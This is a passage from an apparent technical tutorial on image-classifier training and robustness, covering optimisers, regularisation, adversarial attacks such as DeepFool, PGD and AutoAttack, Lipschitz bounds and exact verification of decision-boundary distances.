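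Ordinary training doesn't use these two numbers, because it holds the input fixed and changes the weights. An attacker, who changes the input instead, can use both their signs and their sizes. The signs show that raising *x<sub>1</sub>* and lowering *x<sub>2</sub>* increases the loss, and the sizes show that a small change in *x<sub>2</sub>* affects the loss three times as much as the same change in *x<sub>1</sub>*. Moving each by 0.1 in these directions, to (2.1, 0.9), cuts the gap from 2 to 1.6 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.184.

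For a CIFAR-10 image, the same pass gives 3,072 rates, so finding a harmful direction takes no more computation than processing one training example. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack followed gradients of this kind, and adversarial training uses them to alter the training images. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes an attack that doesn't need gradients. It starts from an image of a 6 and makes small random changes, keeping only those that bring the image closer to a particular image of an 8 without changing the network's classification, so the result resembles the 8 but is still labeled a 6. The textbook describes attacks that use the gradient as more efficient.

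Input gradients can also show which parts of a picture most affect a class score. Plotting the size of the gradient at each pixel gives a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. If the highlighted pixels for "hippo" are mostly water, the classifier may label a cat in a swimming pool as a hippo.

### Typical settings

Two papers from 2026 give examples of current training practice. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* trains a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses what it calls the standard setup for vision transformers.

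| Setting | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | SGD with momentum 0.9 | AdamW |
| Highest step size | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | divided by 10 every 50 epochs | 20 epochs of warmup, then a smooth decline |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Data augmentation | flips, crops, slight rotations, colour changes | colour changes, random erasing, random edits, blended images |
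| Epochs | 200 | 300 |

### Initialisation

The starting weights have to be random. If two hidden units began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients and remain identical throughout training.

The size of the random weights matters more as networks get deeper, because the error signal is multiplied at every layer. If each layer halves the signal, twenty layers reduce it to about a millionth of its original size, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than three thousandfold, which is called the exploding gradient problem. When gradients vanish, the last layers train while the first ones hardly change, and the loss may stay close to its starting value. When gradients explode, the loss soon becomes too large for the computer to represent.

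*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* sets the starting weights of its image classifiers with Kaiming initialisation, which draws each unit's weights with a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU, which sets about half of the sums to zero. A unit with 3,072 inputs starts with weights of typical size 0.026.

The choice of activation function and the use of skip connections also help keep the gradient from shrinking as it passes back through the layers. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than a quarter, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink the gradient by a factor of a million, not counting the effect of the weights. An active ReLU unit has a slope of 1, so it doesn't shrink the gradient. A skip connection, *x* + *F*(*x*), has a slope of 1 plus the slope of *F*, so the gradient can travel back through the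 shortcut even when *F* contributes almost nothing.

Poor random initial weights can still prevent a very small network from training well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* trains a network with two hidden ReLU units on the four XOR points and reports a good result only once in three or four attempts, even after 100,000 steps. A likely cause is a hidden unit that starts out inactive at all four points. Its slope is zero at those points, so it never receives a gradient, and the one remaining unit cannot solve XOR. Larger networks can tolerate some inactive units, but a large share of permanently inactive units is a sign of poor initial weights or too large a step size.

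### Step size

Training is slow if the step size is too small, but a step that is too large overshoots. In the worked example, a step of size 1 instead of 0.1 would have pushed the sum in *h<sub>2</sub>* from 1 down to −0.43. The unit would then be inactive at (2, 1), so the gradient from that example would no longer change the unit's incoming weights. A step of size 10 would have reversed the decision at (0, −1) and raised the loss there from 0.31 to 3.79.

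In practice, researchers try several step sizes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep from 0.001 to 1.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by SGD with momentum. The usual value of 0.1 generally worked well. But the right value depends on the update rule, as the table of recipes shows. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports training a plain multilayer network with a step size of 0.1, about thirty times the best value for AdamW. Under every update rule but one, the held-out loss ended at 2.30, the value for guessing among ten classes. The step size is probably too large if the loss swings widely, shoots upward or settles at the guessing level, and probably too small if the loss is still falling steadily when training ends.

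Most training recipes change the step size during training. Large steps make quick progress early, and smaller ones let the weights settle later. In one set of runs in *BUMP* (2026), the step size rises from 0.000001 to 0.1 over the first epoch (the warmup), then falls along a cosine curve over the remaining 249 epochs. Many recipes also clip the gradient, which means shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a limit such as 1. In the worked example the gradient's length is 0.86, so clipping at 1 would leave it unchanged.

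### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Plain SGD uses only the gradient of the current minibatch. Momentum adds up recent gradients, typically multiplying the old total by 0.9 before adding the new one. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel. This speeds up progress along a long, gentle slope and damps swings across a steep one. Momentum requires storing one extra number per weight.

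Adam also adjusts the step for each weight separately. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write its rule as

*w* ← *w* − *η m* / (√*v* + *ε*),

where *m* is a running average of the weight's gradient, *v* a running average of the squared gradient, and *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the very first step *m* equals the gradient and √*v* its absolute value. All twelve numbers in the small network would then move by almost exactly *η*, whether their gradient was 0.119 or 0.477. Weights with small gradients therefore don't fall behind. AdamW, the version in general use for vision transformers, adds weight decay as a separate term.

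Muon, a newer method, treats the weights of a layer as one table and rescales the update so that all the independent directions in the table count equally. Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Vision Transformers*, trained the same vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes with each method and reached 81.2% accuracy with Muon, compared with 66.2% with AdamW. They found smaller gains in convolutional networks.

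*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Muon's advantage over AdamW holds after accounting for training time and tuning. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, a small vision transformer gained 6.8 percentage points from Muon. Muon trained at about a third of AdamW's speed but was still ahead after equal time. On small language models, AdamW did slightly better for the same time. Muon was also more sensitive to poorly chosen settings. With a setting picked at random from 23, its loss averaged over training was 13.7% worse than with the best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. The models were small and ran on a single processor, so the timings may not hold for larger ones. *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* (2026) tested plain multilayer networks on spreadsheet-like data and found that most alternatives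 performed close to AdamW, while Muon was best overall.

SGD with momentum remains common for training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, including in research on adversarial inputs. It is simple, and using the same method as earlier work makes the results comparable.

### Weight decay and data augmentation

A network can fit its training images by learning coincidental patterns in the data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of a collection in which some dogs are white but no cats are. A network trained on it may learn that white animals are dogs, and then misclassify white cats. The sign of such overfitting is training accuracy well above test accuracy.

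Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In AdamW, the program multiplies each weight by 1 − *ηλ*, where *λ* is the chosen strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps moving it away from zero. Weights that detect features common to most cats and dogs lower the loss on many examples, so they stay large, while weights that help only with a few white dogs may shrink. Too much decay keeps the network from fitting even the training images.

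Data augmentation changes the training images in ways that should not change their class. For small photographs, researchers commonly add a border of 4 pixels, crop a random square of the original size and flip it horizontally half of the time. A 32 by 32 pixel image then has 81 possible crops, each in two orientations, which gives 162 versions. The changes must suit the data. Flipping is suitable for photographs of trucks, for example, but not for digits, because many are no longer digits when mirrored.

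Vision transformers usually get stronger regularization. Mixup blends two images and their targets, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Label smoothing changes only the targets, moving a little of the probability, often a tenth, from the correct class to all classes equally.

Stronger augmentation does not always improve accuracy. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Southworth and colleagues' full recipe raised accuracy with AdamW from 59.5% to 66.2%. On photographs of plants, where some species have very few examples, adding blending and label smoothing lowered accuracy with AdamW from 71.0% to 63.6%. With Muon, the full recipe raised accuracy on both collections. Augmentation that is too strong for the network or the length of training keeps both training and test accuracy low.

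Low accuracy on both can also mean that the network is too small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* trains a network with two hidden layers of four units each on MNIST digits. The network classifies just over 80% of the digits correctly, but less than 60% of the fives. A linear classifier gets about 90% of all the digits right.

### When to stop

Training loss usually keeps falling as long as training continues, so it is a poor guide to when to stop. Researchers set aside part of the training data as a validation set and check the loss or accuracy on it at regular intervals. Early stopping ends training when the validation loss begins to rise and keeps the weights from when that loss was lowest. This saves computing time, but a brief rise can end the run too soon, and schedules that shrink the step size assume a run of fixed length. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) follows a common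 compromise by training vision transformers for a full 300 epochs and reporting results for the weights that did best in validation.

The test set should play no part in this choice. Picking the best of many sets of weights by their test accuracy favours those that did well on the test images by chance, so the reported accuracy comes out too high.

### What the loss leaves out

Multiplying both logits of the original small network by 10 widens the gap between them at (2, 1) from 2 to 20 without moving the boundary, as the previous section showed. This scaling also cuts the loss from 0.127 to about 0.000000002. The gradient step, which did move the boundary, reduced the loss only to 0.070.

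*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, in general, once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. The loss on one example is ln(1 + Σ *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>), with one term for each wrong class, where *g* is the correct logit minus the wrong one. If every *g* is positive, scaling up the logits shrinks every term. A misclassified example has at least one negative *g*, and its loss grows once the scale is large enough, so errors on the training set limit the scale.

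Gradient descent does take this shortcut. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks without weight decay on tasks such as adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales the logits. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached 0.9 in the output layers. The effect is probably weaker in an ordinary image classifier, because photographs are much harder to memorise than arithmetic puzzles and weight decay counteracts the scaling. Even so, the loss can fall late in training without any change in the decisions.

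Very large gaps also cause rounding errors. Barron and colleagues explain that standard software adds *e*<sup>−gap</sup> to 1, and with ordinary 32-bit numbers the sum rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 16.6. At a gap of 20, the computed loss and the error signal on A's logit are therefore both exactly zero. The signal on B's logit is still nonzero, but without A's signal the small network's input gradient points along (1, −1) instead of (1, −3). An attacker who followed it would take a longer path to the boundary and might conclude that the boundary is farther away than it is.

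Two of the settings above limit the scale of the logits, and therefore confidence. With AdamW and weight decay, Barron and colleagues found that the gap levels off at about ln(1/*ε*), which is 18.4 for the usual *ε* of 0.00000001. Label smoothing sets a much lower limit. If the targets in the small network are 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 19, or 2.94, and multiplying the network's logits by 10 raises the loss from 0.23 to 1.00. Neither setting includes the distance to the boundary in the loss.

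Confidence is a poor basis for comparing networks because logits have no natural scale, as *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) argues that inputs farther from the boundary typically have larger logits. Logit size could therefore help rank a single network's inputs by distance from the boundary, but it doesn't give that distance in pixels. Ruan and colleagues report that networks trained with Muon have larger logit gaps than those trained with Adam or SGD, and higher accuracy on corrupted images. The accuracy is better evidence of robustness because rescaling the logits cannot change it.

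The distance to the boundary depends on both the gap and how fast the gap shrinks as the input moves. Cross-entropy on unaltered examples depends only on the gap, though gradient descent may still favour some of the many solutions that fit the data over others. Paiton and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with standard training, which classified 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Changes to the images with an L2 length of 0.1 reduced this to 51.43%, and changes of length 0.25 reduced it to 1.91%.

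## Locate the decision boundary and measure its distance

If the logit gap is a linear function of the input, the distance to the boundary is exactly the size of the gap divided by the length of its gradient. In a real network, the gradient changes from one linear region to the next, so researchers either search for a point where the input crosses the boundary, which shows that the boundary is no farther away than that point, or prove that no crossing exists within some radius. These methods take anywhere from one backward pass to hours of computing for a single input.

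### The distance when the gap is linear

Call the gap *g* and its gradient *w*. If an input moves by *r*, a linear gap changes by *w · r*. Among all moves of the same L2 length, the one straight against the gradient lowers the gap most, by its own length times the L2 length of *w*. The distance to the boundary is therefore

*g* / ‖*w*‖<sub>2</sub>,

where ‖*w*‖<sub>2</sub> stands for the L2 length of the gradient.

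At the input (2, 1), the small network from the earlier sections has a gap of −*x<sub>1</sub>* + 3*x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 = 2. The gradient is (−1, 3) and its length is √10, or 3.162, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2 / 3.162 = 0.632. The shortest move to the boundary is (0.2, −0.6). It leads to (2.2, 0.4), where both logits equal 1.8.

The L-infinity distance counts only the largest change to any input number, so the best move changes every number by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the gap. The gap then falls by the sum of the absolute rates, 1 + 3 = 4, for each unit of movement. The distance is therefore 2 / 4 = 0.5, and the move ends at (2.5, 0.5). With *n* input numbers, the L2 distance to a flat boundary is between 1 and √*n* times the L-infinity distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, √*n* is about 55.

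Both results assume that the gap stays linear between the input and the decision boundary. It does here, because the nearest border of the linear region is the diagonal *x<sub>1</sub>* = *x<sub>2</sub>*, which is 0.707 from (2, 1) in L2 and 0.5 in L-infinity.

The training step in the previous section raised the gap at (2, 1) from 2 to 2.62 and the length of its gradient from 3.162 to 3.206. The L2 distance grew from 0.632 to 0.818 because the gap increased by a much larger factor than the gradient. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes both the gap and the gradient ten times as large, so the distance stays the same.

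With more than two classes, the calculation has to cover every competing class, because the class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. If a class trails the top score by 2 and the gap shrinks by 10 per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.2 away, while a class that trails by only 1 but whose gap shrinks by 2 per unit has a boundary 0.5 away.

### Searching for a crossing

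The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It moves every input number by the same amount *ε* in the direction that raises the loss:

*x* + *ε* sign(gradient of the loss).

This takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass for each value of *ε* the researcher tries. At (2, 1) the signs are plus for *x<sub>1</sub>* and minus for *x<sub>2</sub>*, so *ε* = 0.5 leads to (2.5, 0.5), the nearest boundary point in L-infinity. The method is exact for any linear classifier with two classes.

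In a network with bends, the gradient's signs at the starting point can be wrong farther along. The input (1, 2) lies in the top wedge of the small network, where the gap is *x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>* + 1 = 4. Both signs are positive there, so the step lowers both numbers by *ε*. This keeps *x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>* at −1, so the second hidden unit stays off and the gap never falls below 1. The step therefore never reaches the boundary, however large *ε* is, even though the boundary passes through (1.6, 0.2), at an L2 distance of only 1.90.

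Binary search along a chosen direction needs no gradient. It starts with two inputs that the network puts in different classes, tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends are still in different classes, and repeats. Ten halvings shrink the interval to less than a thousandth of its original length. Moving straight down from (1, 2), this search finds the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 2, where the gradient-sign step found nothing. From (2, 1), moving down gives 0.667, close to the true distance of 0.632, but moving right gives 2, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the direction. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, search between pairs of training examples from different classes to find points on the boundary, then take further measurements around those points.

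A line can cross the boundary several times, and binary search may settle on a crossing that is not the first. Testing evenly spaced points along the line can also miss a narrow region. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed this on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their exact method, which computes every bend in the network's output along a line, found a stretch of "strong left" advice that the sampled points had missed inside a longer stretch of "weak left".

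Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the formula for linear gaps repeatedly. At each step, their method

1. computes the gap to every competing class and the gradient of that gap,
2. divides each gap by the length of its gradient and picks the class with the smallest result,
3. moves the input to where the boundary with that class would be if the gap were linear.

The search stops when the predicted class changes. It often ends exactly on the boundary, so the method then lengthens the whole change by 2% to cross it. From (2, 1), a single step reaches (2.2, 0.4), and lengthening that step by 2% gives a measured distance of 0.645.

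Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the L2 length of DeepFool's changes with that of the gradient-sign step on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DeepFool's changes were typically about five times shorter, and more than ten times shorter on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because the gradient-sign step alters every pixel equally, which keeps the change small in L-infinity but not in L2, and because the team used one value of *ε* for each network, large enough to flip 90% of the images. The slow optimisation that Szegedy's team used in 2013 is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, it found changes about as short as DeepFool's but took over 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for DeepFool and 0.18 for the gradient-sign step.

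DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point, and it can fail altogether. From (1, 2), its first step leads to (−1, 0), where both hidden units are inactive. The gap there is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the next step would divide by zero. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues tracked boundary distances during training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). When DeepFool failed in this way, they added random noise to the image and ran it again until it succeeded.

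Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a crossing within a fixed limit. It takes many small gradient steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the input back to the nearest point within both the limit and the valid pixel range. Repeating the search with different limits gives a distance. A run can start from the original image or from a random point within the limit, and this choice sometimes determines whether it finds a crossing. With an L-infinity limit of 1.6 around (1, 2), the allowed inputs form a square that contains part of the boundary. A run that starts at (1, 2) stalls just beyond (−0.5, 0.5), where both hidden units switch off. A run that starts anywhere in the right wedge reaches (2.6, 0.4), which the network assigns to B. That wedge covers about 24% of the square, so ten random starts have a 93% chance of finding a crossing.

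### Upper bounds from searches, lower bounds from slopes

When a search finds a change that flips the class, the length of that change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because no shorter change than that distance can flip the class. For example, if the change has length 0.7, the boundary is at most 0.7 away. If the search finds nothing, the boundary may be far away or the search may be poor, as at (1, 2).

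A lower bound on the distance to the boundary has to rule out every shorter change to the input. One way to get such a bound is to limit how steeply the gap can change anywhere. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number *K* such that moving the input by any distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* times *d*. If the gap has a Lipschitz constant of *K*, it cannot fall from *g* to zero within a distance shorter than *g* / *K*. The formula for a linear gap also divides *g* by a slope, but it uses the slope at one input, while *K* is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

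The simplest way to find an upper bound on *K* is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change in its input. ReLU never lengthens a change, so the product is at least as large as the network's true constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also states this rule for convolutional layers.

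In the small network, the first layer turns a change (*a*, *b*) into (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), which is always √2 times as long. The gap is then *h<sub>1</sub>* − 2*h<sub>2</sub>* + 1, whose gradient has length √5. Multiplying the two lengths gives √10, or 3.162, so the boundary is at least 2 / 3.162 = 0.632 from (2, 1). The upper bound was also 0.632, so this is the exact distance. At (1, 2), the lower bound is 4 / 3.162 = 1.26, but the true distance is 1.90, because the gap's slope in the top wedge is much less than √10.

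The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a version that uses one constant *L* for the whole list of logits. The guaranteed distance is then *g* / (√2 *L*), with the √2 because the gap involves two logits, which can move towards each other. For the small network, the layer-by-layer value of *L* is 2.288, and the guarantee at (2, 1) drops from 0.632 to 0.618.

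The layer-by-layer bound is almost useless in large networks. It assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and that every ReLU passes the change through in full. Usually neither is true, and the errors multiply across layers. An overestimate by a factor of 2 in each of 50 layers makes the bound too large by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>.

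Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how much the estimates differ. They trained a small ReLU network on three classes of points in a square. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points sampled across the square. The layer-by-layer product was 389.1, about 2.7 times the larger figure. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at the sampled images. A lower bound on the distance to the boundary that uses such a product is far smaller than any change a digital image can represent.

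Khromov and Singh argue that the slopes at real images reflect the network's behaviour much better than the product does. They mixed the thousand ImageNet images with the steepest slopes to look for steeper points in between, and the slopes less than doubled. This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but not a proof. Dividing a gap by the steepest slope found so far only estimates the distance, because the boundary could be closer if the slope is steeper at a point no one has sampled.

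*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. For vision transformers, even the product rule fails, because the slope of ordinary attention has no upper limit over the whole input space.

The bound improves if it only has to hold near one image. Within a small neighbourhood, many hidden units stay on or stay off throughout, which limits the slopes that can occur. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) goes through the network layer by layer, computing which values are reachable from the neighbourhood and using them to narrow the slopes for the next layer. Another approach replaces each ReLU with looser linear constraints that a solver can handle efficiently. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to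 Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), for MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the upper bounds from PGD were between 1.5 and 5 times the lower bounds from this approach. The ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained to make such proofs easy. These comparisons covered only ten images because the tightest version of the method required a lot of computation.

### Exact verification

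The exact distance for a ReLU network can be computed by finding the nearest boundary point in each linear region and taking the closest one. This is possible because there are finitely many regions and the nearest point within each is easy to compute. In the small network, two of the four regions contain a piece of the boundary. From (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is 0.632 away in the right wedge and 2.15 away in the bottom wedge, so the distance is 0.632. The line containing the bottom wedge's piece comes within 0.354 of (2, 1), but that point is outside the wedge, where the wedge's linear formula does not apply.

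Twenty units can already produce a million regions, so solvers avoid going through them one by one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's sum *s* always lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, its output *y* has to satisfy

*y* ≥ *s*, *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≤ *s* − *l*(1 − *a*) and *y* ≤ *u a*.

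With *a* = 1, these conditions force *y* = *s*, and with *a* = 0 they force *y* = 0, so they describe ReLU exactly. The solver looks for the shortest change that gives some other class at least as high a logit. It can discard a group of combinations when the best case in that group is worse than a solution it already has. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a formulation of this kind, with one on/off variable per ReLU, to test methods meant to speed up such solvers.

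Many units need no such variable. Suppose we want to know whether changing each number by up to 0.4 can flip the small network's decision at (2, 1). Within that range, *x<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>* stays between 2.2 and 3.8, and *x<sub>1</sub>* − *x<sub>2</sub>* between 0.2 and 1.8. Both units are therefore active throughout, so the gap is linear and never falls below 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, which means the decision cannot flip. Tjeng and colleagues computed such ranges before starting the main search. On one MNIST network, the average time was 3.5 seconds per image when they computed the ranges only for images near the one in question, and 58 seconds when they computed them for all possible images.

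The same team verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, at an L-infinity limit of 0.1, they established that 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial input and proved that the rest had none. This was a great advance on earlier solvers, one of which could take a few hours to verify a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). But 100,000 ReLUs is still a modest number, since a single convolutional layer can have more than 50,000. The speed also depends on how many units keep the same state near an image. If an exact solver runs out of time, it doesn't determine whether an adversarial input exists, so the result is as inconclusive as a cruder method's would be.

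Exact distances, computed on small networks, show how close the searches come to finding the smallest change. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and tried to turn each of ten digits into each of the nine other classes. For each case they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the length of the change plus a penalty that applies until the target class scores highest. An exact solver then ran a binary search between zero and the length the attack had found, checking at each midpoint whether an adversarial input existed within that distance.

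The solver finished 38 of the 90 cases for L-infinity. In those cases, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average, with a mean length of 0.042 compared with 0.038. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter, because gradient descent had started off away from the nearest boundary crossing and settled on a farther one. Random starting steps did not help much. A good search can therefore measure the average distance fairly well but still be far off for a particular image. The 52 unfinished cases may have been harder, and the attack may not be as accurate on larger networks.

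### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Most papers report robust accuracy rather than distances. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after the worst change an attack finds within a stated size limit. If the attack finds every adversarial input, this equals the share of inputs that are classified correctly and lie farther from the boundary than the limit. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five images and the other four have L-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1. At a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how close the failures were to the boundary, so it would still be 40% if the two smallest distances rose to 0.03.

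An attack can miss adversarial inputs, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. Proofs give a lower bound. For one MNIST network and a perturbation limit of 0.3, the two bounds are close. Croce and Hein (2020) measured 93.96% in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%.

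"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" introduced AutoAttack, which became the usual test of defences against adversarial attacks. Many defences had looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure for the defence if any of them succeeds.

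- The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. The steps start at twice the limit. At set intervals the attack halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and it resumes from the best point so far.
- Another version of PGD replaces cross-entropy with a ratio, the gap divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 the ratio is 2/4, and multiplying them all by ten gives 20/40, so confidence alone cannot hide the slope. This attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
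- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, using linear approximations much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. It makes up to 5,000 random trial changes and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from recent papers on defences, excluding those that behave randomly. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for four CIFAR-10 networks at limits of about 8/255. Each network is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

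| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Reported robust accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

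The attacks roughly agree on the Madry network, which was adversarially trained. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly. PGD on cross-entropy alone would have given the Pang network a robust accuracy of 89%, when it is actually zero. FAB found no adversarial examples on the Xiao network, where random search did best.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it can miss adversarial inputs, especially if a defence blocks all four of its attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against it. The leaderboard covered more than 120 networks when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular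 benchmark. It also cites a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, who advise researchers to use several kinds of attack, check that each has converged and design attacks against the particular defence.

### How measurements go wrong

Vanishing gradients make a network look more robust than it is. As the previous section showed, a very large logit gap can make the loss gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on the Atzmon network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD on cross-entropy barely worked. When they divided all the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate result. Rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so a robust accuracy that changes with the scale must be wrong.

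Burfitt and colleagues met the same problem in 2026 when estimating how much of the input space lies near the boundary, which they do by taking gradient-sign steps from many random points. As they trained networks for many epochs past the lowest test loss, points away from the boundary increasingly had tiny gradients, many of them exactly zero in the computer's arithmetic. The step then often failed to find a crossing, which would make the boundary seem smaller and more distant. They recommend a different attack for such regions. Another sign of the problem, besides zero gradients, is that a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. On the Pang network, for example, random search reduced accuracy to 36%, while PGD on cross-entropy left it at 89%. Rescaling the logits does not always help. In the left wedge of the small network, the gradient is zero because both units are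 off, and only a different starting point helps.

Using too few steps has the same effect. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so they cannot reach a limit of 8/255. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps grows, that is a sign of this error. Adding steps may not be enough, so researchers also need to vary the step size. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at several fixed step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value their self-adjusting version reached.

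Raising the perturbation limit also tests whether an attack works. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the network must assign to a single class. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then cannot exceed 10%, the share of test images in each class. If measured accuracy under an attack is higher, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

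Searching outside the valid pixel range makes the boundary seem closer than it is. For example, the background of an MNIST digit is 0, so lowering it produces values that don't form an image. Clipping the values to the valid range only at the end may undo the change of class. It is better to enforce the range during the search, as PGD does after every step and Tjeng and colleagues do in their solver. A simple check is to look for values below 0 or above 1 in the final input.

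Paiton and colleagues used binary search to find boundary crossings along random directions within chosen subspaces, and kept only the crossings that were valid images. They found such crossings in at least 40% of the directions for a network with standard training and at least 60% after adversarial training. Their averages therefore leave out directions in which the image would reach the edge of the pixel range before the boundary, and these probably include many of the longest distances.

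Distances also depend on how the software scales its inputs, so a result that looks several times better or worse than others on the same data may simply use a different scale. Many programs subtract the average pixel value from each image and divide by the standard deviation before running the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes about 0.125, and a reader who overlooks this will think the boundary is four times as far away. Goodfellow and colleagues used changes of 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, but preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the two numbers do not show which change was larger in the original images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead divide each distance by the L2 length of the image, so a distance of 0.02 means 2% of that length.

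## What measurements show around ordinary inputs

In networks with standard training, the decision boundary lies very close to almost every test image, often in dozens of perpendicular directions. The classes are far enough apart for the boundary to lie farther from the images. In CIFAR-10, even the most similar pair of training images from different classes is more than six times as far apart as the usual attack limit of 8/255.

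### Fifty directions from each image

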